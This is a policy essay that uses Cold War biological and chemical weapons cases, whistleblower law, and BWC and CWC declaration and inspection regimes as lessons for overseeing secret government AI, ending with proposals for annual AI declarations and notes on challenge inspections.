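Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Leningrad institute in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did secret weapons research. In late October 1989, while visiting France, he asked Britain for asylum. According to the National Security Archive, he described Biopreparat's enormous scale to British officials, who quietly told the Americans. The network he described employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*.

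Western agencies had suspected a Soviet weapons programme since at least the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but they had little idea of its size. After the United States gave up its own biological weapons, Western governments cut budgets and closed some of the intelligence desks that followed the subject. A senior British official called the threat "nebulous" in 1979. An institute director could explain what people were working on inside the Biopreparat buildings that satellites could only photograph.

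Pasechnik defected about 15 years after Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, and the public learned of the programme later still. President Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in December 1989, where he had other urgent business, including the future of Germany. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and in January 1993 The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik, noting that the British press had never done so before. Secrecy protected Pasechnik and made private diplomacy easier, but it also excluded legislators and voters from the matter for more than two years.

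Ken Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992, had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief since 1988. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and says the ministries of defence, agriculture and health all took part. Saxon (2001) reports in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* that Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's account. The two men held different jobs and left three years apart, so their agreement is good evidence about Biopreparat.

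Alibek is less reliable on events he did not witness. He claimed that the Soviet army had used a biological weapon to cause a disease outbreak among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. He had reached this conclusion as a student, from wartime medical records. Later researchers argued that the outbreak was natural, because the disease was already spreading in the region before the battle. Western scientists also doubted his claim that Soviet researchers had combined two dangerous viruses into one. Alibek later ran companies that did biodefence research for the US government, so he stood to gain financially if the threat seemed grave.

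Even senior Biopreparat managers lacked the clearances to know how Soviet leaders had made the main decisions about the programme. An insider at an AI project could have the same problem. An engineer who adapted a surveillance model for an agency might know its error rate but not whom the agency had used it to watch.

### Mirzayanov's prosecution

Vil Mirzayanov worked for almost three decades at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents now called Novichok. *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov*, a profile from his publisher, Outskirts Press, reports that he first objected through the institute's usual channels, without success. In 1991 he hinted at the programme in a short newspaper article. His employer and the KGB noticed it, though almost nobody else did, and he lost his job early in 1992.

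In September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, tried again in the weekly *Moscow News*. They alleged that Russia had tested a powerful new chemical weapon in apparent violation of an agreement with the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*. Mirzayanov published no formulas, but the authorities arrested him on October 22 for disclosing state secrets. The charge made the article more believable because it implied that the weapon existed.

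The authorities released Mirzayanov in November 1992, tried him behind closed doors in January 1994 and jailed him again for several weeks. He told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that he thought the trial was meant to frighten other scientists. On March 11 the acting prosecutor general dropped the case, finding that he had committed no crime (the Iofe Foundation's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*). Foreign pressure probably helped. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) reports that the United States had protested and that Yeltsin was eager to see the matter end. A Moscow court later awarded Mirzayanov compensation, but a higher court overturned the award (The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*).

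This disclosure was quick by the standards of secret weapons research. A laboratory accident at the institute crippled the chemist Andrei Zheleznyakov in 1987, and the public learned of it in 1992. Even so, attackers used a Novichok agent in 2018 against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned such weapons because of their purpose, but its members did not add Novichok agents to the treaty's list of named chemicals until 2019, 27 years after the article.

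### Ronald Maddison and the Porton Down veterans

Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, volunteered for a test at Porton Down in May 1953. Researchers exposed him to the nerve agent sarin, and he died the same day. His family believed he had volunteered to help find a cure for the common cold.

In Britain, a coroner investigates an unexpected death at an inquest, which is normally public. The University of Kent's *Cold War at Porton Down* describes how the coroner held Maddison's inquest in secret, for reasons of national security, and attributed the death to "misadventure". BBC News reports that Maddison's father agreed to say only that his son had died in "an unfortunate accident while on duty". Because of this secrecy, the public learned almost nothing from the inquest.

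The case reopened because another former serviceman, Gordon Bell, complained to the police that Porton had tricked him into a similar test. Wiltshire Police began an inquiry, Operation Antler, in 1999 and received more than 400 complaints from veterans, according to Statewatch's *Cover-up over Porton Down "volunteer" sarin experiments*. Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone, but the police findings persuaded the Lord Chief Justice to order a new inquest. In November 2004 the jury returned a verdict of unlawful killing, 51 years after Maddison's death.

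The Ministry of Defence set out to challenge the verdict, then reached a deal with the family in February 2006. It accepted that its gross negligence had killed Maddison. But The Independent's *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death* reports that the government successfully argued there was too little evidence that he had not consented, which infuriated other veterans. Prosecutors reviewed the files again and still brought no charges. In January 2008, nearly 55 years after Maddison died, the ministry agreed to pay 360 veterans £3 million, or about £8,300 each, and apologised without admitting liability.

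The veterans could not have sued much earlier, because many did not know what Porton had given them, and a sick veteran could not demand records as the police could. Leigh Day's *Porton Down tests declared unethical*, a statement by some of their lawyers, says the men had only recently learned which chemicals were involved.

American victims face further obstacles in court. James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing, and researchers secretly gave him LSD. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could not sue, because his injury arose from military service. In 2013 the court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law, again five to four, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Someone whom a secret AI model wrongly selected for surveillance would probably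 lose for the same reason, and would have no illness to make them suspect anything.

### The lawful route for a cleared employee

An insider may be the only person who can report a fault in a classified model. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes the lawful reporting route for employees and contractors of US intelligence agencies, which starts with an inspector general.

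The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress. The inspector has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

If the inspector rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go directly to the committees, but must first notify the agency's head through the inspector and follow the head's instructions for protecting secrets. No court can review how the agency handles the complaint.

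A complaint about AI could fail because the definition of an urgent concern excludes a "difference of opinion" about public policy. An engineer's report that managers falsified a model's test results should qualify. But if she reports that 1,000 trials were too few for a model that will screen a million people, her managers can call it a disagreement about policy.

A complaint filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, took far longer than three weeks to reach congressional leaders, who received it on February 2, 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that it alleged she had restricted access to classified information for political reasons, and that the inspector general who first reviewed it did not find the allegation credible. The complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of holding up the complaint, which her office denied (Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard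 is holding up a complaint about her actions*).

Complainants are entitled to instructions on contacting the committees safely, even if the inspector disbelieves them. This complaint may have been groundless, but the complainant still had no instructions three weeks after it reached Congress, according to a letter from two senior Democrats (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). The law made the director responsible for providing the instructions, and the director was also the subject of the complaint.

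The Senate intelligence committee proposed a remedy that summer. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a section that would require inspectors general to provide the instructions within seven days, and another that would require the director to report novel uses of AI to the committees before agencies deploy them. The two could work well together, since an employee who knew that such a report was false could contact the committees that had received it. The previous year's intelligence act, part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has four sections on AI but none on whistleblowers.

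### Protection against reprisal

The first law on intelligence whistleblowers, passed in 1998, set out how they could complain but did not specifically protect them from punishment. President Obama gave employees that protection in 2012, and Congress wrote it into law in 2014. Contractors were not covered until January 2018. Contractor coverage matters for AI because employees of private companies do much of the technical work. Agencies may not dismiss people, demote them, withhold their pay or revoke their security clearances for a lawful disclosure. Losing a clearance can end a career in this field even if the person formally keeps the job.

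Enforcement is weak. An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the agency's inspector general, who can recommend a remedy, but the agency's head can reject it. The employee can then ask for a panel of three outside inspectors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What Are My IC Protections?* explains that the intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene one, and that the panel has 270 days to reach a decision. The agency can reject the panel's decision too.

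The law also does little to protect whistleblowers' anonymity. Inspectors general must generally keep a complainant's name secret, but this duty does not bind other officials who learn the name. The Project On Government Oversight's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* points out that the law has no explicit remedy when somebody exposes it.

### Would the AI whistleblower bills cover classified work?

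Two proposals in Congress would protect people who report dangers from AI, but neither was written for secret government projects. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which senators of both parties introduced in 2025, would cover workers who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered a reprisal could win reinstatement and double back pay. The worker could also go to court if the Labor Department did not decide the case within 180 days, whereas intelligence employees have no comparable right to sue.

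The sponsors mainly wanted to stop AI companies from silencing staff with nondisclosure and severance agreements, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026)). That month two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section is similar to the Senate bill but defines an AI violation more narrowly, as a breach of federal law. However, it also protects other disclosures listed in an existing law for federal employees, including reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

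| Person reporting a fault | Would the two AI proposals help? |
|---|---|
| Company engineer working on an unclassified model | Yes, if the fault fits the bill's definition |
| Company engineer with a clearance, working on a classified model | Only for a lawful disclosure, so secret details must still go through official channels |
| Intelligence agency employee | Probably not |

The last answer follows from both texts' definition of an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce or in an activity affecting it. A court would probably not read that as including the CIA. The second answer also offers less protection than it appears to, because both texts protect only a "lawful" act, and it would be a crime to tell a Labor Department official who lacks the right clearance about a compartmented model. Neither text mentions classified information or names a cleared official to receive it.

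Congress could fix this fairly easily by adding intelligence agencies to the definition of an employer and listing the inspectors general and the intelligence committees as recipients. It could also let a judge hear reprisal cases in a closed courtroom. Agencies would object that judges should not second-guess clearance decisions, but the judge could award back pay without changing those decisions.

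### What The Intercept's lawsuit obtained

A reporter without a source inside an agency can still request its documents. The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act for its contracts with AI companies. One document they received contained the request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

Biddle reports that the clause appears in a version of the contract labelled P00003. OpenAI and the government signed a separate page on February 6, 2026, which indicates that they agreed that day to a version with the same label. OpenAI says the final text left the clause out. An adviser to the under secretary for research and engineering suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. The copy is heavily redacted, so readers cannot tell from it whether the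 final contract included the clause.

The lawsuit nevertheless revealed that the Pentagon wanted to change how a commercial model behaves, and it led OpenAI to state on the record that it had refused. Official overseers had done neither in public. If OpenAI's statement is false, an employee who has seen the contract now knows there is something to report to an inspector general.

Contracts are unusually easy to obtain because many are unclassified, even when the work is classified. Requests under the same law produced far less about the White House's framework for testing models. A request also has to describe the documents it seeks, which is hard when no outsider has heard of the project. A contract can show what the Pentagon asked for, but not how often the resulting model makes mistakes.

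### The case against leaks

US law does not protect an intelligence employee who gives classified information to the press. DeVine explains that the official procedures for reporting complaints exist partly to keep secrets safe while Congress investigates. For example, a member of an intelligence committee can read a complaint about a targeting model in secret, but publishing the same details in a newspaper could show an enemy how to fool the model.

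A leaker may also misjudge the damage. In a compartmented programme, hardly anyone sees enough to know which detail would expose a source or ruin an operation, and nobody can withdraw a document once it is public. Even a well-meaning leaker takes a decision that voters have entrusted to somebody else. To the Soviet government, Pasechnik and Alibek had handed military secrets to its main rivals. Their defections are easier to defend than most leaks because the Soviet programme violated a treaty and the country had no independent body to hear a complaint.

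Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, is the hardest American case to judge. In 2013 he gave journalists many secret files, and said that official channels offered contractors no protection. The House intelligence committee later concluded that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. But he revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the collection illegal, and Congress ended it. The intelligence committees already knew about the collection, so a complaint to them would probably have changed nothing.

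The lawful route is therefore weakest when the overseers have already approved the activity. A leaker who goes to the press instead can expect severe punishment. Reality Winner, another contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for leaking one report, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that a leak served the public interest.

The harm from an AI leak depends greatly on what is leaked. A report that a military model failed its tests and went into service anyway reveals much less than the model's weights, just as Mirzayanov could expose a weapons programme without printing a formula. Even a report of failed tests might help an enemy find weaknesses, which is a good reason for whistleblowers to try the inspector general and the committees first.

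## International declarations and voluntary visits

Governments can also tell each other about dangerous research without waiting for a leak. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have done so since 1987 in annual reports called confidence-building measures. These reports are meant to reduce suspicion, but nobody verifies them. The Soviet Union filed them while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the United States omitted three secret projects from its reports.

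Even unverified reports can be useful, because suspicions are often wrong. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915, of which 18 probably never had a programme. A government that believes a false accusation against its rival might start a programme in response, although Cross and Carus caution that nobody can say confidently how often this has happened.

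### What the forms ask

BWC members agreed on the exchange in 1986 and extended it in 1991. The six current forms cover high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on April 15. A state with nothing to report can tick a box on the cover sheet.

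The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 members. A record 113 states filed reports in 2024, and 108 had filed in 2025 by September 12, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, but only 63 had filed every year for the previous six years.

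States that submit a report choose whether to make it public or share it only with other governments. In 2025 about 65% chose to restrict theirs, so an outside researcher could read current reports from about one member in five.

Governments can read all of each other's reports but mostly don't. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a meeting transcript, the head of the support unit described a poll of about 60 officials, most of whom help prepare their own country's report. Only 7% regularly read other countries' reports, while 59% rarely or never did. The poll was informal, but these officials are the people most likely to be interested in the reports.

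Many of the officials who fill in the declaration forms have no legal authority to demand information from other parts of their own government. A diplomat who asks the defence ministry about its laboratories may receive an incomplete list and pass it on in good faith.

### Why a false report has no consequence

For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts about the reporting system. Many worried about false or missing information, and some said states were unlikely to report anything incriminating. The reports are not legally binding, and members disagree about whether they have to file them. No official body checks a report's accuracy or asks a government to explain a discrepancy. The support unit has four staff and no power to investigate.

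A state that suspects another of lying can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia tried both in 2022, when it accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Western governments considered the accusation baseless. The consultations ended without agreement, and the Security Council then rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation by three votes to two, with ten abstentions. Russia could veto an investigation if Western governments brought a well-founded complaint against it.

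The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, when Biopreparat was at its height. In 1992 Russia used the form on past programmes to admit that offensive work had continued until that March, but it said little about production, and Britain and the United States found the account incomplete. In April 2025 the US government again stated that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia still files reports, but they do little to settle whether it has one.

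Some states have added voluntary visits to make their reports more believable. In November 2018 Georgia let 22 experts from 17 countries tour a public health laboratory that Russia had accused of secret weapons work. The experts reported nothing suspicious. Russia declined its invitation and kept making the accusation. A voluntary visit can reassure undecided governments but is unlikely to persuade one that benefits from the accusation.

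Preparing a report can also help the government that files it. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that the work had helped them understand their own laboratories and find gaps in their laws. A government that had to list its secret AI projects every year might discover that two agencies were adapting the same model and that neither had tested it properly.

### The visits to Russia

Britain and the United States tried to get better evidence by sending experts to Soviet laboratories. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected, they pressed Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. At Vector, a virology institute in Siberia, an employee told the British biologist David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, which the institute was not supposed to have. Senior staff quickly denied it. The visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union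 had a weapons programme, but their hosts admitted nothing.

A Soviet team toured American sites that December, including Fort Detrick and Dugway. Ken Alibek, who had not yet defected, was on the team. He later wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive programme. By his account, Soviet officials still wanted the team's report to say it had one.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement that began the trilateral process. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research. Each country agreed to let the others visit its non-military biological sites at any time to resolve doubts, with protection for commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow once the three governments agreed on the rules.

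Western teams visited several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, which officially made animal vaccines, they found bunkers built to survive an attack and far more production capacity than the vaccine business seemed to need. They could not tell from the buildings alone whether anyone still planned to use them for weapons. In return, Russian teams visited Pfizer sites in the United States and a vaccine plant in England. The Russians also treated old or unusual equipment as suspicious, and Pfizer's experience seems to have made American drug companies more wary of foreign inspectors.

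The visits to military laboratories never happened. Russia wanted strictly equal treatment, including access to sites in other countries that it connected with the American programme, while Britain and the United States wanted Russia to account fully for the Soviet programme first. Many of the officers who had run that programme still had senior jobs and had good reason to keep foreigners out. The talks faded in the mid-1990s without a formal end. As far as the public record shows, no Western team has inspected Russia's three main military biological laboratories, including Compound 19, the source of the Sverdlovsk leak.

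Western leaders did not press the matter as hard as they might have, because they also needed Russia's cooperation on securing its nuclear weapons and did not want to weaken Yeltsin, whose control over the military was uncertain. They had more success with funding. In the 1990s the United States began paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and the joint projects regularly brought American scientists into several former Biopreparat institutes. Institutes that needed grants had a reason to let visitors in, but the military laboratories did not need the money.

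The three governments postponed the hardest question, access to military sites, and the other two had little leverage when Russia refused to settle it. A similar agreement on AI could easily begin with tours of civilian data centres and go no further. Governments should agree on the rules for visiting at least one military site before any visits begin.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Meanwhile, BWC members were trying to write binding rules for everyone. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a panel of government experts concluded in 1993 that declarations combined with inspections could deter violations and increase confidence in the treaty. Negotiations on a supplementary agreement, or protocol, followed and were difficult from the start. In a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), even the word "verification" was in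 square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on.

The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise in April 2001. States would have to declare their most relevant sites, and a new organisation would visit some of them at random to encourage accurate declarations. A state could also demand an investigation of a suspected violation. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would fix it.

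The US government gave three main reasons. The visits would probably not catch a government that was cheating, because a weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary one and the government could leave a secret site off its list. The visits could also expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. And some states might use the protocol to attack export controls on sensitive equipment.

Supporters replied that inspectors did not have to catch every cheat to be useful. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (Harvard Sussex Program, 2001) argued that declarations, visits and investigations would reinforce one another and make a government less certain that it could hide a weapons programme. A false declaration would also breach a binding agreement. The draft let the host limit what visitors saw, and American chemical companies were already accepting inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

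The US government was probably right that the visits would often have missed a small, well-hidden programme, because the trilateral visits had shown that a laboratory can look ambiguous even to experts. But this was a weak reason for preferring the existing system, which had the same problem and no visits. The objection that visits could expose biodefence secrets was stronger, and it soon became clear that the United States had such secrets.

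### Three secret projects

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed American projects begun under President Bill Clinton. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. In Bacchus, the Pentagon investigated whether a small group could set up a germ factory with equipment from ordinary suppliers, using only harmless substitutes. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to test whether the American vaccine would protect soldiers against it. None of these projects appeared in the annual US reports to other BWC members.

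President George W. Bush's administration said all of this was lawful defence. The treaty allows work with dangerous agents for protective purposes, and protecting people from a weapon is hard without knowing how it works. According to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the CIA feared that the Soviet bomb was for sale and built a copy only after failing to buy one. The copy had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said officials from several agencies had reviewed the work carefully.

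Critics thought that the projects eroded the treaty. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) reports that some US officials thought the research "tests the limits" of the convention. The treaty allows protective work on agents, but its separate ban on weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes has no stated exception for defence. Lawyers in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether a copy of a bomb broke this rule. Rosenberg and Leitenberg (2001), in *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?*, also argued that no defence can protect civilians from biological weapons, which would make such research harder to justify.

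The legal case seems fairly strong for Bacchus and Jefferson and weaker for Clear Vision. Leaving all three out of the reports is harder to defend, since one of the forms asks for a summary of biodefence research. The United States could have reported that it was studying how terrorists might produce biological weapons without revealing how to do it. If Western intelligence had found an unreported germ bomb in Iran, few American officials would have accepted that it was for defence.

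The CIA had reason to keep the tests secret. A public report might have warned the bomb's sellers that the agency was looking for them, and even a restricted report would have gone to every other BWC member, including Russia. But the United States could have reported the tests in general terms once they were over.

The Times in London reported that people saw the projects as one reason the US rejected the protocol. Asked whether the two were connected, Clarke said "Absolutely not". She then said the protocol would make biodefence very difficult, which she called one of its main faults. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the BWC review conference adjourned for a year.

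### The biological weapons talks in late 2026

BWC members did not return to verification in earnest until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. It covers seven subjects, including verification, transparency and help for poorer countries. It works by consensus, so any member can block the result. The group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. The treaty's members held their annual meeting that December. According to the meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they ended the three-day meeting on its first day. Russia had objected, and CBW Events (2025) found that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave it explicit support.

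By August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the working group's draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to the support unit's figure in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the remaining text included some of the hardest questions. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned language about "legally-binding" measures. Members disagreed about trade restrictions and about how much of the future work should require consensus. Any state can withdraw its agreement to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails.

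The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Even a successful session would not change that soon, because the draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, and the next review conference, in 2027, would have to approve the plan. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement.

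SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an AI verification initiative for the BWC. Software could compare the annual reports with scientific papers and trade records and flag discrepancies, which would be useful because few officials read the reports. But someone would still need the authority to demand an explanation for any discrepancy.

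### What states declare about military AI

International declarations on military AI are mostly promises about how states will behave. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, test it throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding and has no reporting form.

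A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has included more of the major powers but has recently lost support. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

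United Nations efforts involve more states but have produced less specific commitments. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, for a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking states for their views. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly later called for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. A separate group of government experts has been working on possible rules for autonomous weapons under an older treaty on conventional arms, but that work does not cover a model that selects people for surveillance.

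These declarations can still influence a government from inside. An officer who thinks a targeting model needs more testing can point out that the country has promised to test such systems. But other governments have no way to check a general claim that a state's military AI is well tested. They could disprove a more specific declaration, such as that the state has three sites and had no serious accidents last year, by finding a fourth site or a hidden accident.

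### A useful declaration on government AI

Governments could produce a short annual report on the AI that their defence and intelligence agencies build or adapt, modelled on the BWC forms but with better follow-up. The most useful entries would be those that outsiders had some chance of checking.

| Entry | What the state would report | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Location, operator and power supply of each large computing site | Satellite images, power lines and building work, but not what the computers are doing |
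| Large training runs | Number of runs above an agreed size, with dates and rough computing used | Whether the declared sites could have done the work |
| Adapted models | Original model, company and general purpose | Company records and published contracts, if the company may disclose them |
| Accidents | Date, general type of failure and any effects outside the agency | Accounts from victims, companies and foreign networks |
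| Responsible official | Name, office and contact details | Whether the person exists, holds the post and answers |

The first two entries can be checked against each other. Suppose a state declares one site that uses 100 megawatts. If each AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site can run roughly 70,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those chips can carry out about 2 × 10^26 operations in three months. Efficient new chips might do several times more. But if intelligence shows that the state trained a model with 10^28 operations in that time, the state almost certainly had or rented another site.

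Adapting a commercial model might take only 10^22 operations, which by the same calculation the site could finish in about six minutes, and no satellite could detect that. Most known government AI development in the United States consists of adapting commercial models, so a declaration limited to large training runs would miss nearly all of it. The company that supplied the model would often be the only outsider able to confirm a declaration's entry on adapted models, and an agency could avoid even this check by downloading an open model.

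Accidents would be the easiest entry to falsify if the damage stayed inside a classified network. But a model that entered a foreign hospital's computers would leave evidence that the foreign government could compare with the declaration. States should have to report such an accident within days as well as in the annual report.

Naming an official would be a small burden for a state. Spies might target that person, so a government could choose a senior official whose job is already public. The official would need the clearances and legal power to demand information from every agency, which many of the people preparing BWC reports lack. The Pentagon has moved away from this kind of openness by removing names from the website of its Super Intelligence Office.

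The declaration should cover defensive work too. An agency might build a model that attacks computer networks to test its own defences, and a rival that discovered the model would have the same doubts other countries had about Clear Vision. The state could declare this kind of research and name who is responsible for it without describing the model's methods. A public version could give regions instead of exact locations, while other participating governments received more detail.

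States could still lie, so they should agree in advance on what happens when a report looks wrong. Any participant could send a written question and expect an answer within, say, 60 days. If a government did not answer, a small secretariat would publish that fact, even if the question was confidential. Participants could also meet every year to discuss the reports, an idea that 77% of the officials in the BWC poll supported. Russia and China might refuse to join at first, but the 35 states that signed at A Coruña could begin without them and learn which questions governments are willing to answer.

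## International inspections

Foreign inspectors can make a false declaration much riskier by visiting the sites a government has listed and, sometimes, ones it has not. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have accepted such visits since 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because a protocol that would have created them failed in 2001. The CWC's inspectorate, the OPCW, has confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, but Syria hid part of its arsenal from it for more than a decade. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors with far wider powers exposed a secret biological weapons programme, largely by tracing the country's purchases.

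### A routine inspection

Each year, CWC members declare the sites that make or use certain chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents with few other uses, and inspectors may visit any declared site that produces them. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that have been used as weapons but that industry needs in bulk, such as phosgene. Inspectors visit a site that makes these chemicals only if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year. They may also visit many plants that make more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year, because the owners could convert the equipment to make poisons.

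*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for British firms, describes how the OPCW selects sites and how much notice it gives. The OPCW uses software to select sites based on the risk each one poses and the time since its last inspection. In Britain, inspectors visit a Schedule 1 site every two or three years on average. The OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country to inspect a Schedule 1 site, 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site, and five days for any other site.

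A team usually has two to four inspectors. British officials meet them at the airport, check their equipment against an approved list and stay with them throughout. One of the escorts is a technical adviser from Porton Down. The company being inspected then gives a briefing of up to three hours, because the inspectors know little about its manufacturing process beforehand.

The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and sometimes take samples. They check whether the declaration is accurate, whether the site is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals, and whether anyone is diverting declared chemicals to a banned purpose. A Schedule 2 inspection can last up to 96 hours and a Schedule 3 inspection up to 24 hours. The team then has up to a day to write its report.

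Between April 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society, which calls the routine ones "cooperative events". Routine inspections are a good way to catch a company's careless bookkeeping. But a government with a secret weapons plant would leave it off its declaration, so the software that selects sites for inspection would never pick it.

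### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections, in which one member demands that inspectors visit any place in another member's territory. The accusing state has to name the site, explain its suspicion and supply the information behind it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets a timetable for the remaining steps.

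| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team's arrival |
| Team reaches the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| Team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

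The host can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting anyone in. It would struggle to dismantle a nerve-agent plant and remove every trace in that time, especially with inspectors at the gates for most of it. But five days would be more than enough to move an AI model elsewhere and delete it from the site. Sending two terabytes of model weights over a 10-gigabit connection would take less than half an hour. An engineer could also carry the model out on a drive in a pocket, because inspectors at the gates are allowed to check departing vehicles but not people or their private cars.

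Once the team is inside, managed access lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors don't learn a company's recipe. They may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose at random.

If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The final report must describe how much access the host gave and whether that was enough for the inspectors to do their job, so a host that covers everything can't easily claim that the inspection cleared it.

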